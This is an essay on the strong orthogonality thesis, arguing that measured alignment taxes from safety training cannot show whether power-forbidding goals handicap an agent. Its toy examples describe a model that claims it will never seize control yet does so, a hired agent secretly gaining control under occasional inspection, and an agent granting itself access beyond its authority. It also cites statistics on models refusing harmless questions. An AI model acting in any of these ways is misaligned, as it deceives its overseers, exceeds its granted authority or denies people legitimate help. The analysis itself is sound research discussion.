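# Why the costs of safety training cannot settle whether restricted goals handicap an agent

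## The strong orthogonality thesis, restricted goals and the alignment tax

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their abilities from vast amounts of text. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This safety training sometimes lowers a model's scores on tasks unrelated to safety, such as translation, and researchers call this loss an alignment tax. The orthogonality thesis, an older idea from the philosophy of artificial intelligence, is the idea that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. In its strong form, the thesis is that an agent pursuing a goal faces no difficulty beyond that of achieving it.

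Some readers take the alignment tax as evidence against the strong orthogonality thesis. They reason that safety training gives a model a restricted goal, meaning one that rules out some means or outcomes regardless of what else they would achieve, and that the model then performs worse. They conclude that restricted goals handicap agents, so an agent whose goal rules out gaining power should be less capable than one that may use any means.

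*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, comes close to this inference. It argues that an AI devoted to a goal as thin as making paperclips incurs an "alignment tax", because it has to keep translating a human-scale notion of bent wire into whatever physics it comes to believe. But the essay borrows only the term. Its argument is about which agents would win a long competition, it uses no test scores, and it grants that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist. The inference from scores goes further, because it draws a conclusion about agents in general from a measurement on particular models.

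### The weak and strong forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard statement of the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." A final goal is one that an agent values for its own sake. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. On this view, nearly every combination of the two describes a possible agent, including a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom admits a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. He also notes that a possible combination may not be easy to build.

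Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, contains both the weak and strong forms of the thesis, as distinguished by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to the weak form, for any tractable goal, meaning one that a feasible amount of computation can find ways to achieve, there is a possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be inefficient, convoluted or blind to facts about itself. The only hard question it must answer is which courses of action lead to a high score on its goal.

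The tractability condition rules out some silly counterexamples, in which an agent fails because of the goal itself. No agent can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, and no one could work out how to make a cryptographic hash of the universe's quantum state come out as zero as often as possible.

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong orthogonality thesis with a story in which aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that humans make. People would know how to go about it. They would estimate how many paperclips a plan would yield, look for better plans, and eat or do some metallurgy where that helped. The strong thesis holds that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could work all this out at least as well as one that makes them for pay.

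We can easily describe a world in which the strong orthogonality thesis is false. In that world, an agent might keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and the same defect might weaken its reasoning about everything else. A superintelligence without the defect, hired to make paperclips, would then make more of them than one that wanted them for their own sake.

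*General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper defending a slightly narrower thesis, gives a reason to expect that restricted goals don't handicap an agent. People who are threatened or paid a salary work hard at goals they would never have chosen, and they are no less intelligent for it. A single program could combine the worker and the employer. One part would check progress and reward the other part, which would work for the reward, so the whole program would be an agent with the first part's goal. The checking part can be quite simple. This gets close to the strong thesis, but I wouldn't call it a proof, because the construction works only for goals whose progress the checker can measure, and running the checker takes some computation.

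Yudkowsky's Arbital entry also defines "tractability" narrowly, so that a defender cannot protect the thesis by filing every new difficulty under that term. It covers only the search for external actions that achieve external results. If an agent found it unusually hard to keep pursuing U, or to design successors that pursue U, that difficulty would count against the thesis. It is less settled how large a shortfall would refute the thesis. In the comments below the entry, Yudkowsky proposes that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maker could be about 95 percent as cognitively efficient as any rival with equal resources. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a stricter standard in mind, under which the ratio approaches 1 as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99 percent confidence was much too high even under a laxer standard.

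Both forms of the thesis are claims that at least one suitable agent could exist among all possible designs, so a particular design may fail without refuting them. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that is mathematically defined to care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to care about making diamonds out in the world, but some other design might do the job. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Orthogonality is expensive* makes the same point about cost, saying that the thesis is only that intelligence and goals need not be bound together, however often they are. A language model that does worse after safety training is likewise one design from one training process. A critic of the strong thesis needs a reason why every design with the goal in question would fall short.

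The strong orthogonality thesis does not cover goals that dictate how the agent must think. Yudkowsky's example is the goal of making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. This goal prescribes a thought process as well as a result. *General purpose intelligence* also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent.

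### Goals that rule out power

A power-forbidding goal is a restricted goal that rules out gaining resources, influence or control beyond a set limit. It can't rule out all gains because any agent needs some resources to act. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, defines power-seeking as actions that mainly serve to increase control, influence or surplus resources beyond what short-term survival requires. Under this definition, an agent is seeking power if it pushes for factory mergers to control wages, but not if it changes factories to avoid starving.

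For example, an agent that runs a single paperclip factory might have the goal of making as many paperclips as it can without controlling a second factory or holding more cash than a fixed reserve. Any future in which it exceeds either limit counts as a total failure, however many paperclips it makes. The strong thesis covers this goal because the goal concerns factories and cash. The thesis would exclude a goal that forbade the agent to think about power or to become more intelligent.

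The aliens can write the same limits into their contract by offering a million dollars per paperclip, but nothing at all if the contractor ever acquires a second factory. A contractor on those terms will probably make fewer paperclips than an unrestricted one. This doesn't count against the strong thesis, because the thesis compares the restricted contractor with an agent that holds the restricted goal as its own. Both have one factory, so the thesis fails only if the agent runs its factory worse than the contractor does, or keeps within the limits less reliably.

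Real restrictions tend to be looser. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's governing document for its model Claude forbids the model to "kill or disempower" humanity. This rules out some outcomes regardless of their benefits, but an AI could in principle gain a lot of money and influence without breaking the rule.

Power is a good test case because many goals give an agent a reason to want it. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Acquiring resources is one such aim, because matter, energy and computing time can serve almost any project. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep checking that it has made 32, provided the extra checks don't interfere with anything else it cares about.

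Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts the idea into decision theory. Each position an agent might reach, t, comes with a set L(t) of lotteries, the probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. For an agent with utility function u, the value of the position is that of its best available lottery:

u(t) = max u(l), over all l in L(t).

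If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some more, its value can't be lower, whatever the agent wants, because the agent can ignore options it dislikes. Tarsney mentions aversion to power itself as one possible final goal. For an agent with that goal, the comparison changes because holding the extra power makes the final outcomes worse, so the more powerful position no longer offers all the old lotteries.

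The inference about handicaps needs only the modest claim that power often helps, which is hard to dispute. Tarsney proves, however, that we cannot rank many pairs of options by power without knowing the agent's goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) also finds serious obstacles to the much stronger claim that intelligent agents are likely to pursue their goals to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

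### How developers train a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. Nearly all of its knowledge comes from this stage, but after pretraining alone it continues documents and does not reliably answer requests.

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, people write demonstrations, which are good answers to a range of requests, and the model learns to imitate them.

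Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a model's answers, rather than demonstrations, to train it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

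This training was applied to a finished model and took far less computation than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one unit is a day's work at a million billion operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60. The researchers wanted answers that were helpful and truthful as well as harmless. None of these criteria limits an agent's power, so calling the result a model with a restricted goal is an interpretation.

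### The alignment tax

Yudkowsky had the idea of an alignment tax earlier, but Christiano popularized the term. It appears on the main slide of a talk he gave at EA Global, an effective altruism conference (Christiano, 2019, *AI alignment landscape*). In summarizing the slide, Rohin Shah described the tax as the extra technical cost of safety. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano saw two ways to deal with it. People can find ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or they can reduce it by favoring algorithms that are easier to align.

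The term thus began as a way to talk about incentives, which required no view about how goals affect minds. If a safe system costs more or works less well, a developer in a hurry may build the unsafe one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, and with the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness.

Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project at OpenAI, separates three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

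- A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores Z on some capability and the aligned model scores a lower Z′, the difference is a tax on that capability.
- A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who give feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5 to 20 percent of what GPT-3 cost to develop.
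- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned enough to release. OpenAI's first pass through the pipeline with GPT-3 took about nine months, and Leike put a later one at three.

Leike also suggests measuring the performance tax in computation. If the aligned model matches the old score only when it writes two answers to every question and submits the better one, it needs twice the computation, a tax of 100 percent.

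The company bears the development and deployment taxes. They don't affect how capable the finished agent is, so only the performance tax matters for the inference about restricted goals. From here on, "alignment tax" means the measured drop in a model's performance after safety training, compared with the model before or without that training.

The drop in performance can be zero or even negative. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, raised the worry that aligned models might be weaker than raw ones, but found that a prompt of polite and helpful conversations made small models worse at programming and large ones slightly better. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model.

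The size of the alignment tax depends largely on which capability one measures. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading and translation, but their contractors strongly preferred the new model's answers to the old one's. *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) argues similarly that capability has several aspects, and that a developer can constrain some while leaving others alone. It therefore objects to the common assumption that any constraint on an AI system must carry a large alignment tax.

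## Three ways a goal that forbids power could cost an agent

Someone who says that a power-forbidding goal makes an agent less capable could mean any of three things.

- The output cost is what the agent fails to produce because its goal rules out some means, even when it plans perfectly.
- The skill deficit is how much worse the best agent that holds a goal does at it than an equally resourced agent merely paid to pursue it.
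- The competitive loss is how far the goal lowers the agent's chance of beating its rivals, or its share of whatever they are competing for.

The strong orthogonality thesis is only the claim that the skill deficit is zero. It could be true even if a goal had a large output cost and made the agent holding it lose every contest.

### A ten-step example

Suppose an agent has ten steps in which to make as many units of some product as it can. If it works directly, it makes 1 unit a step, or 10 in all. It could instead spend the first three steps gaining control of the local supply of raw material. It would make nothing during those steps but 3 units in each of the remaining seven, or 21 in all. Waiting lowers the total, since an agent that works directly for j steps before seeking control makes 21 − 2j units.

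An agent whose goal forbids gaining control can only work directly, which yields 10 units, so the output cost is 21 − 10 = 11. An agent rewarded for making the product under the same rule has the same choices and also makes 10, so the skill deficit is 10 − 10 = 0.

How much the rule reduces output depends on the agent's circumstances. If the agent had four steps instead of ten, seeking control would leave it one productive step, in which it would make 3 units. Working directly would make 4, so the rule would not reduce its output. With five steps, the rule would reduce its output by 1 unit.

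How much the rule reduces an agent's output also depends on the risk of failure. Suppose that trying to gain control fails half the time, and that an agent that fails works directly for its last seven steps. Trying for control then yields 14 units on average, 4 more than the agent would produce under the rule. Once the chance of failure passes 11 in 14, or about 79 percent, direct work is the better plan and the rule no longer reduces output. Tarsney expects risks of this kind to be common if future AI agents live in a crowded world like the present one, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

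### Why removing options can't raise the best score

The example is one case of a general result. Let P be the set of all plans open to an agent, and let A be the smaller set that its goal allows. Let f(p) be the score of plan p on an unrestricted yardstick, one that counts units and ignores whether the agent broke the rule. Call the best allowed plan a. Since a also belongs to P,

max f(p) over P ≥ f(a) = max f(p) over A.

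Removing options therefore can't raise the best score, and it lowers the score only if every best plan in P used a removed option. For example, if control yielded 10/7 of a unit a step instead of 3, both approaches would make 10 units, so forbidding one of them would not lower the best score.

The output cost appears only under an unrestricted measure. Under the agent's own goal, any plan that gains control scores zero, including the one that makes 21 units, while direct work scores 10.

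Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reach the same result by adding options. Extra resources never hurt an agent, and they have positive value whenever its best strategy includes an action that requires them. Tarsney identifies a case in which the gain is certain. Sometimes a more powerful position lets an agent take any lottery it could have had before and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, whichever outcomes it prefers. Any agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will then strictly prefer the extra power. Money, energy and computing time come close to expanding an agent's options this way, which suggests that a ban on gathering them will leave nearly any agent at least slightly worse off, though a ban on one particular tool may well do no harm.

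The result is about the best available plan, which a poor planner may not find. Suppose an agent believes that gaining control takes three steps when it really takes eight. It goes ahead, has two productive steps left and makes 6 units, 4 fewer than it would have made under a rule against gaining control. Real agents make such mistakes, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no realistic system can literally maximize expected utility. A restriction can therefore raise an actual agent's score, though it can't raise an ideal agent's.

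The proof also assumes that the rest of the world doesn't react to the restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts kicking a rock down a hill, which requires some physics, with kicking a person down it, who will try to dodge. Having fewer options can be an advantage against opponents who anticipate one's choices. According to the encyclopedia, the conquistador Cortez burned his own ships in full view of the Aztecs, who concluded that he must have good reason to expect victory and withdrew.

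*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives a cleaner example. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes a binding $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. With the lost bet included, any higher price would cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or nothing, and the buyer has saved up to $4,000 by giving up the freedom to pay more.

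This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof gives every plan a fixed score, whereas in the house sale removing one option changes the value of another. An offer of $16,000 may fail while the seller knows that the buyer could go higher, but it succeeds once the seller knows that the buyer can't.

The same could happen to an agent whose goal forbids power. Suppose the neighbors fear a takeover and obstruct any agent that might attempt one. Gaining control now takes eight steps, and direct work yields only half a unit a step. An unrestricted agent can make at most 6 units. An agent that everyone knows will never seek control works undisturbed and makes 10, so its output cost is minus 4. But the neighbors must be able to see the restriction and believe in it. Schelling points out that a commitment the other side can't see is a needless loss of flexibility. And if the unrestricted agent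 could bind itself just as credibly, it would also make 10.

Where nobody reacts, simple reasoning shows that banning useful means reduces an agent's output. Experiments can help measure the loss in a particular setting, but they are not needed to show that it exists. A believer in the strong thesis should also expect this loss, because making many units without gaining control is harder than making them by any means.

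### What a skill deficit would look like

Suppose every possible agent with the restricted goal had to spend two of its ten steps making sure it kept that goal, while a hired agent could work for all ten. The agent with the goal would make 8 units and the hired agent 10. That deficit of 2 would be evidence against the strong thesis. The 11 units of output cost are not evidence against it, and a shortfall in just one badly trained agent would not be either.

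For the comparison to be fair, the two agents also need equal resources and the same rule, and the employer has to pay for actual obedience rather than the appearance of it. If the employer inspected only occasionally, a hired agent might secretly gain control, make 21 units and collect its fee. It would look far more skilled than the agent that held the goal, but it would be pursuing the different goal of not getting caught.

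An agent with no appetite for power need not be less resourceful in general, even though an unambitious person can be. If a better tool would raise its output without breaking the rule against gaining control, it has enough reason to build one, even if it doesn't value efficiency for its own sake. Arbital makes a similar argument about curiosity. A paperclip maker that cares only about paperclips would still study electromagnetism if it expected the knowledge to lead to more paperclips. A critic who thinks neglecting the subject would handicap it is assuming that the knowledge would help, and a competent paperclip maker could work that out too.

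This reply works as long as the agent can see which actions would help. A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that the ease of finding strategies for a goal is little evidence of how hard the goal is to keep. The commenter grants that an agent that can modify itself will try to keep its goals, but doubts that it can always become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. If keeping the goal took constant effort, the agent could understand electromagnetism perfectly and still fall behind. The reply about curiosity makes it plausible that an agent with a stable goal has no deficit, but leaves open whether every goal can be kept stable without such effort.

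### Competitive loss and the 95 percent standard

The output cost and the skill deficit are each a comparison of two scores. Working out a competitive loss also requires knowing who the rivals are and what the contest rewards.

If the restricted agent from the example competes with an unrestricted one and whoever makes more takes the whole prize, the restricted agent loses 21 to 10, and its chance of winning drops from one half to zero. If the two share the prize in proportion to their output, it gets 10/31, or about 32 percent, instead of 50. If a law binds both agents to the same rule, they are even again, and an agent with no rivals doesn't face this kind of loss. An agent can lose in these ways without being any less skilled than its rival. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, with its argument about who would win a long competition, is mainly about this kind of loss.

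A goal that forbids power is more of a handicap here than most unusual goals are. An agent that wants only to make people happy can copy a ruthless rival by gathering resources for as long as the rivalry lasts, then using them to make people happy. An agent whose goal forbids power can't do this, because its goal rules out gathering the resources.

Competition also affects how large a skill deficit people will tolerate. An agent that made 9.5 units where the hired agent made 10 would meet Yudkowsky's 95 percent standard, but it would fail Christiano's stricter one if the gap were permanent. Neither standard applies to the drop from 21 to 10, which comes from the rule.

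Yudkowsky asked whether an AI that served human values at 95 percent efficiency would be at any real disadvantage in colonizing other galaxies or in a race to take over the world. In the comments on Arbital's entry, Christiano called such a loss of efficiency regrettable but far from catastrophic, and offered a toy model. Two projects compete, one with a 5 percent disadvantage, and whichever is more productive takes over the world. Each project's productivity depends partly on luck and follows a log-normal distribution with a spread of a factor of 2, so about two thirds of projects fall between half and twice the typical productivity.

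Write s for ln 2, or about 0.693, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent draws from a standard bell curve. The logarithms of the two productivities are

weaker project: ln 0.95 + s·Z₁

stronger project: s·Z₂

The weaker project comes out ahead when s(Z₁ − Z₂) is greater than −ln 0.95, which is 0.0513. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation of √2, so s(Z₁ − Z₂) has one of 0.693 × 1.414 = 0.980. With Φ as the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, the chance of being ahead is

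Φ(−0.0513 / 0.980) = Φ(−0.052) ≈ 0.48.

The disadvantage lowers the weaker project's chance of coming first from 50 percent to 48, because luck affects the outcome much more than a gap of that size. Christiano adds that the gap matters more when there is less luck, when the race is long enough for luck to average out, or when there are more competitors. If the spread were a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the weaker project's chance would be about 35 percent. In a field of a hundred otherwise equal projects with the original spread, a 5 percent disadvantage would cut a project's chance by about 17 percent, from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 120, compared with a cut of 4 percent when there are only two projects.

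In the ten-step example, the restricted agent makes 10 units for every 21 its rival makes, so it is about 48 percent as productive. Putting 10/21 into the formula in place of 0.95 gives it about a 22 percent chance of being ahead. A restricted agent with no skill deficit could therefore do far worse in a race than an unrestricted agent with a 5 percent deficit.

Given his other views, Christiano guesses that the real loss from a 5 percent gap might be a few tenths of a percent. He still prefers the stricter standard because he thinks people who aim for full equality are less likely to fool themselves. It is easy, he thinks, to argue sloppily that one approach to AI is 10 percent as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 percent as effective.

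People can also change the conditions under which an agent competes. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* describes a world in which one careful project is far enough ahead of its rivals that it can use safe but inefficient AI. It also mentions political agreements to restrict unsafe AI. The page expresses skepticism about most such schemes, but any that worked would reduce the competitive loss without making the agent more skilled.

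### Harder cases

Many realistic goals would allow some power and forbid only an excess of it. Suppose that control comes gradually in the ten-step example, and that each step spent on it, up to three, adds two thirds of a unit to the yield of every later step. The output cost then depends on where the limit lies:

| Steps the goal allows for gaining control | Units per step afterwards | Total output | Output cost |
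|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 1⅔ | 15 | 6 |
| 2 | 2⅓ | 18⅔ | 2⅓ |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 0 |

The first step toward control helps an agent the most, so allowing a small amount of control removes nearly half the handicap. An agent allowed one step will take it and then stop. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes people in much the same way. Money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that power is useful for many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The first two can be true of an agent with a limit even if the third is not.

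A goal that is indifferent to power is not a restricted goal. An agent that wants only to make units, and doesn't care who controls the raw material, will take control of it and make 21 units. Such a goal neither reduces the agent's output nor protects anyone from the agent.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares demonstrate this with a toy universe made of regions, each containing the same number of bits. The agent wants bits to be 1. It can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently ruins that bit, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip a bit elsewhere. Suppose it doesn't care about one region, where humans might live. If the other regions together start with at least as many zeros as that region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of the region's bits or all but one. If two were left, the agent could always use them to turn one more bit into a 1 in a region it cares about.

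Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove that the agent will exploit a region it cares about if the resources it gains there are worth more elsewhere than the most it could lose in the region. In the ten-step example, suppose the agent dislikes control as much as losing c units. It takes control when 21 − c is more than 10, that is, when c is less than 11. If c is 5, it still makes 21 units, as it would without the dislike, but if c is 12 it makes only 10, as if its goal had forbidden control. Thorstad cautions that theorems like these often model agents without much moral understanding or motivation, so they don't show how much a real system would care.

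Vague rules are the hardest to classify. Suppose the goal forbids "undue influence", and an agent has to spend two of its ten steps working out whether its plans comply, so it makes only 8 units. The skill deficit is still zero, even though this looks just like the deficit of 2 described earlier, because a hired agent with the same vague contract would have to do the same checking and would also make 8. The output cost rises to 13. The proof about removed options covers this case too, because an unrestricted agent could also waste two steps.

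Whether the lost units count as a skill deficit depends on which question took up the agent's time. Whether buying a second warehouse would give it undue influence over the neighbors is a question about the outside world, so the strong thesis allows for the effort of answering it. If the agent instead spent the two steps making sure it would still read "undue" the same way tomorrow, and a hired agent didn't need to do this, the lost units would be a skill deficit. Some rules may be so vague that no fact about the world settles whether an agent has obeyed them. An employer couldn't tell when payment was due under such a rule, so there would be no hired agent's score to compare with.

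## Why one measured gap fits many different costs of the goal

The inference from an alignment tax to a handicap relies on five premises:

1. The safety-trained model scores lower because it does the test task worse.
2. Safety training gave the model a restricted goal.
3. The goal caused the drop, and the method of training did not.
4. The drop is a loss of skill, over and above any output that the goal forbids.
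5. Every other agent with the same goal would suffer a similar loss.

A lower score is direct evidence only for the first premise, and even there it can mislead, because a score can change while the answers stay the same. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On 500 multiple-choice questions, a marking program that accepted only boxed answers reported a gain of 30.6 points. A program that also accepted answers in ordinary text found a gain of 9.8 points in the same outputs, because the original model had often answered correctly without using a box. Across four pairs of models and three tests, 82 percent of the reported gain disappeared in this way, though almost none did for one larger pair. Lyu didn't study safety training, but a change of format could just as easily produce a false loss.

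Small differences may also be noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. Even if fine-tuning always had this effect, an agent that acquired its goal in some other way might lose no general performance.

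Fine-tuning can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to the goal. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how safety updates can interfere with the parts of a network that support other abilities. They add that the choice of data, a badly specified objective, miscalibrated refusals, optimizer settings and oversensitive tests can contribute too. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that developers often train a model on answers it would not have written itself, which disturbs its general reasoning.

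A score can drop without any loss of ability. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a study covering 16 countries, instruction-tuned models refused 23.9 percent of culturally sensitive questions and 12.4 percent of harmless ones. Sometimes a model refused even though its internal probabilities for the possible answers matched human data. A test that marks refusals as wrong would record this knowledge as missing. If the goal requires the refusal, the lost mark is an output cost. If it doesn't, the lost mark is the fault of training that taught the model to refuse too much.

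### The four-part identity

In the ten-step example, the best unrestricted agent makes 21 units and the best agent hired to work under the rule makes 10. Suppose a laboratory trains one model of each kind, and the unrestricted model makes 18 units while the restricted one makes 7. The measured gap is then 11.

Two quantities help explain this gap. The training cost is the gap between the agent a training method produces and the best possible agent with the same goal and compute. The baseline slack is how far the unrestricted comparison model falls short of the best unrestricted agent with the same compute, which here is 21 − 18 = 3.

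Let h be the score of the best possible agent that holds the restricted goal. The skill deficit is then 10 − h, and the training cost is h − 7. The strong thesis implies that h is 10, but nobody has built this agent, so nobody can look up the number. Whatever h is,

18 − 7 = (21 − 10) + (10 − h) + (h − 7) − (21 − 18),

because everything on the right cancels except 18 and 7. In words:

measured gap = output cost + skill deficit + training cost − baseline slack.

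With the known numbers filled in, this becomes 11 = 11 + skill deficit + training cost − 3. The skill deficit and the training cost must therefore add up to 3, but the measurements don't determine how much of the 3 belongs to each:

| Skill deficit | Best score with the restricted goal (h) | Training cost | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 11 + 0 + 3 − 3 = 11 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 11 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 11 |
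| 3 | 7 | 0 | 11 + 3 + 0 − 3 = 11 |

The first and last rows produce the same two scores. If the first row is right, the strong thesis holds for this goal and the laboratory could have trained a much better restricted model, whereas if the last row is right, the thesis is false and the laboratory trained the best restricted model possible.

The gap also equals the rule's output cost of 11, but only because the unrestricted model's slack of 3 cancelled out another 3 units that the restricted model lost. Someone who saw only the gap might wrongly conclude that the rule accounts for everything the restricted model lost.

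We know the 21 and the 10 in the example because ten steps are easy enough for the best agents to plan perfectly. On a harder task, each number would be the best score possible with the available compute. Nobody knows either score for a real language model, so a researcher has one equation with four unknowns.

### Baseline slack and negative taxes

The identity can be rearranged to put the costs of the goal on one side:

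output cost + skill deficit = measured gap + baseline slack − training cost.

A model that holds the goal can't outperform the best possible agent with that goal, so its training cost is never below zero. The goal therefore costs at most the gap plus the slack, or 14 units in the example. The gap alone is a safe upper limit only if the baseline is close to its best. In the last row of the table, the goal costs the full 14 units, 3 more than the gap.

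Suppose the laboratory had instead compared the same restricted model with a poor unrestricted one that made only 5 units. The gap would be 5 − 7 = −2, a negative tax. The output cost would still be 11, the skill deficit and training cost would still total 3, and the slack would be 16.

Real negative taxes may arise in this way. *The case for a negative alignment tax* quotes a 2022 report in which Anthropic found that training for helpfulness and harmlessness improved its large models, though models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters got worse. A commenter on the essay replies that the harmlessness training probably didn't cause the improvement, and expects that a model rewarded only for helpful answers would have been at least as capable. A raw pretrained model is a baseline with a lot of room for improvement because it has not yet learned to use its knowledge on request.

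A better baseline would be a model that gets the same training without the restriction. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its developers removed refusals from the training examples and then rewarded the model for answering every query. Comparing a safety-trained model with such a model would remove from the comparison much of the benefit that both get from learning to follow instructions.

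Extra practice can also hide a cost. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax as the drop from the original model's score and counts any gain as zero. The paper averages scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Safety training raised this average from 45.94 to 47.39 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 73.35 to 73.84 for the 14-billion model, but lowered it from 65.50 to 64.82 for the 7-billion model. The tax on the average is therefore zero for the first two models and 0.68 points for the third.

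However, the researchers had mixed reasoning exercises into the safety training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.80 on one mathematics test before safety training, 90.60 after safety training without the exercises, and 93.06 after safety training with them. The exercises therefore turned a loss of 2.2 points into a small gain, but an unrestricted model could have done the same exercises. The researchers' derivation accounts for this by comparing each combined training step with a step on the reasoning exercises alone.

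### One cheap success and many costly attempts

The best possible agent with the restricted goal must do at least as well as any model that actually holds it. This gives a limit on the skill deficit:

skill deficit ≤ 10 − highest score of any model that holds the goal.

With one restricted model at 7 units, the deficit is at most 3. Suppose other laboratories train 20 more restricted models, of which 19 make fewer than 7 units and one makes 9.5. The limit on the deficit falls to 0.5, which meets Yudkowsky's 95 percent standard. The other 19 models don't affect the limit, and no number of models like them would.

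This is because the thesis asserts that a suitable agent exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of "unicorns exist", which nobody can definitively show to be false, since a unicorn not found in one place might be somewhere else. Arbital applies similar reasoning to the space of possible minds. If a million bits describe a mind, the claim that some mind has a given property has 2^1,000,000 chances to be true, and the claim that every mind lacks it has as many chances to be false. Arbital acknowledges that this argument is very generic and would work for almost any property.

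The strong thesis covers every tractable goal, so a restricted model that made all 10 units would settle the question for the factory rule but only support the thesis for other goals. A critic needs just one tractable goal that handicaps every agent holding it, but a list of disappointing models can't show that such a goal exists.

Some safety methods already have little effect on general capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect from adding synthetic text about AI to a model's training data, and *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports almost no loss on seven tests of general ability. These results would support the thesis for a restricted goal only if the models had acquired such a goal.

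### Low taxes when the goal is missing

A restricted goal could also handicap an agent even if the measured tax is near zero, because safety training may have changed only how the model talks. Suppose the laboratory's restricted model has learned to say that it would never take over the supply of raw material, but still does so whenever it runs the factory. It makes 18 units, as the unrestricted model does, so its tax is zero.

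In this example, no agent that keeps the rule can make more than 10 units, so an obedient model must fall at least 8 short of the unrestricted one. Any smaller gap proves that the model broke the rule. If researchers know how much an obedient agent could achieve, a suspiciously small gap on a task that rewards power is therefore evidence that the training failed.

We get no such warning from most tests because they don't reward power. In the four-step version of the factory task, a good model makes 4 units whether or not its goal forbids gaining control, so the tax is zero. Mathematics exams are similar, since a model can't get a better mark on a geometry problem by gaining influence over anyone.

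Common safety tests may also miss the problem. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) divides agent safety into three parts: doing the task, staying within granted authority, and resisting adversarial control. The usual test records only whether a model refuses or complies, so it leaves out the second part, which is the closest to a power-forbidding goal. A model could pass by refusing requests for weapons instructions and still give itself access to every account on a company's network.

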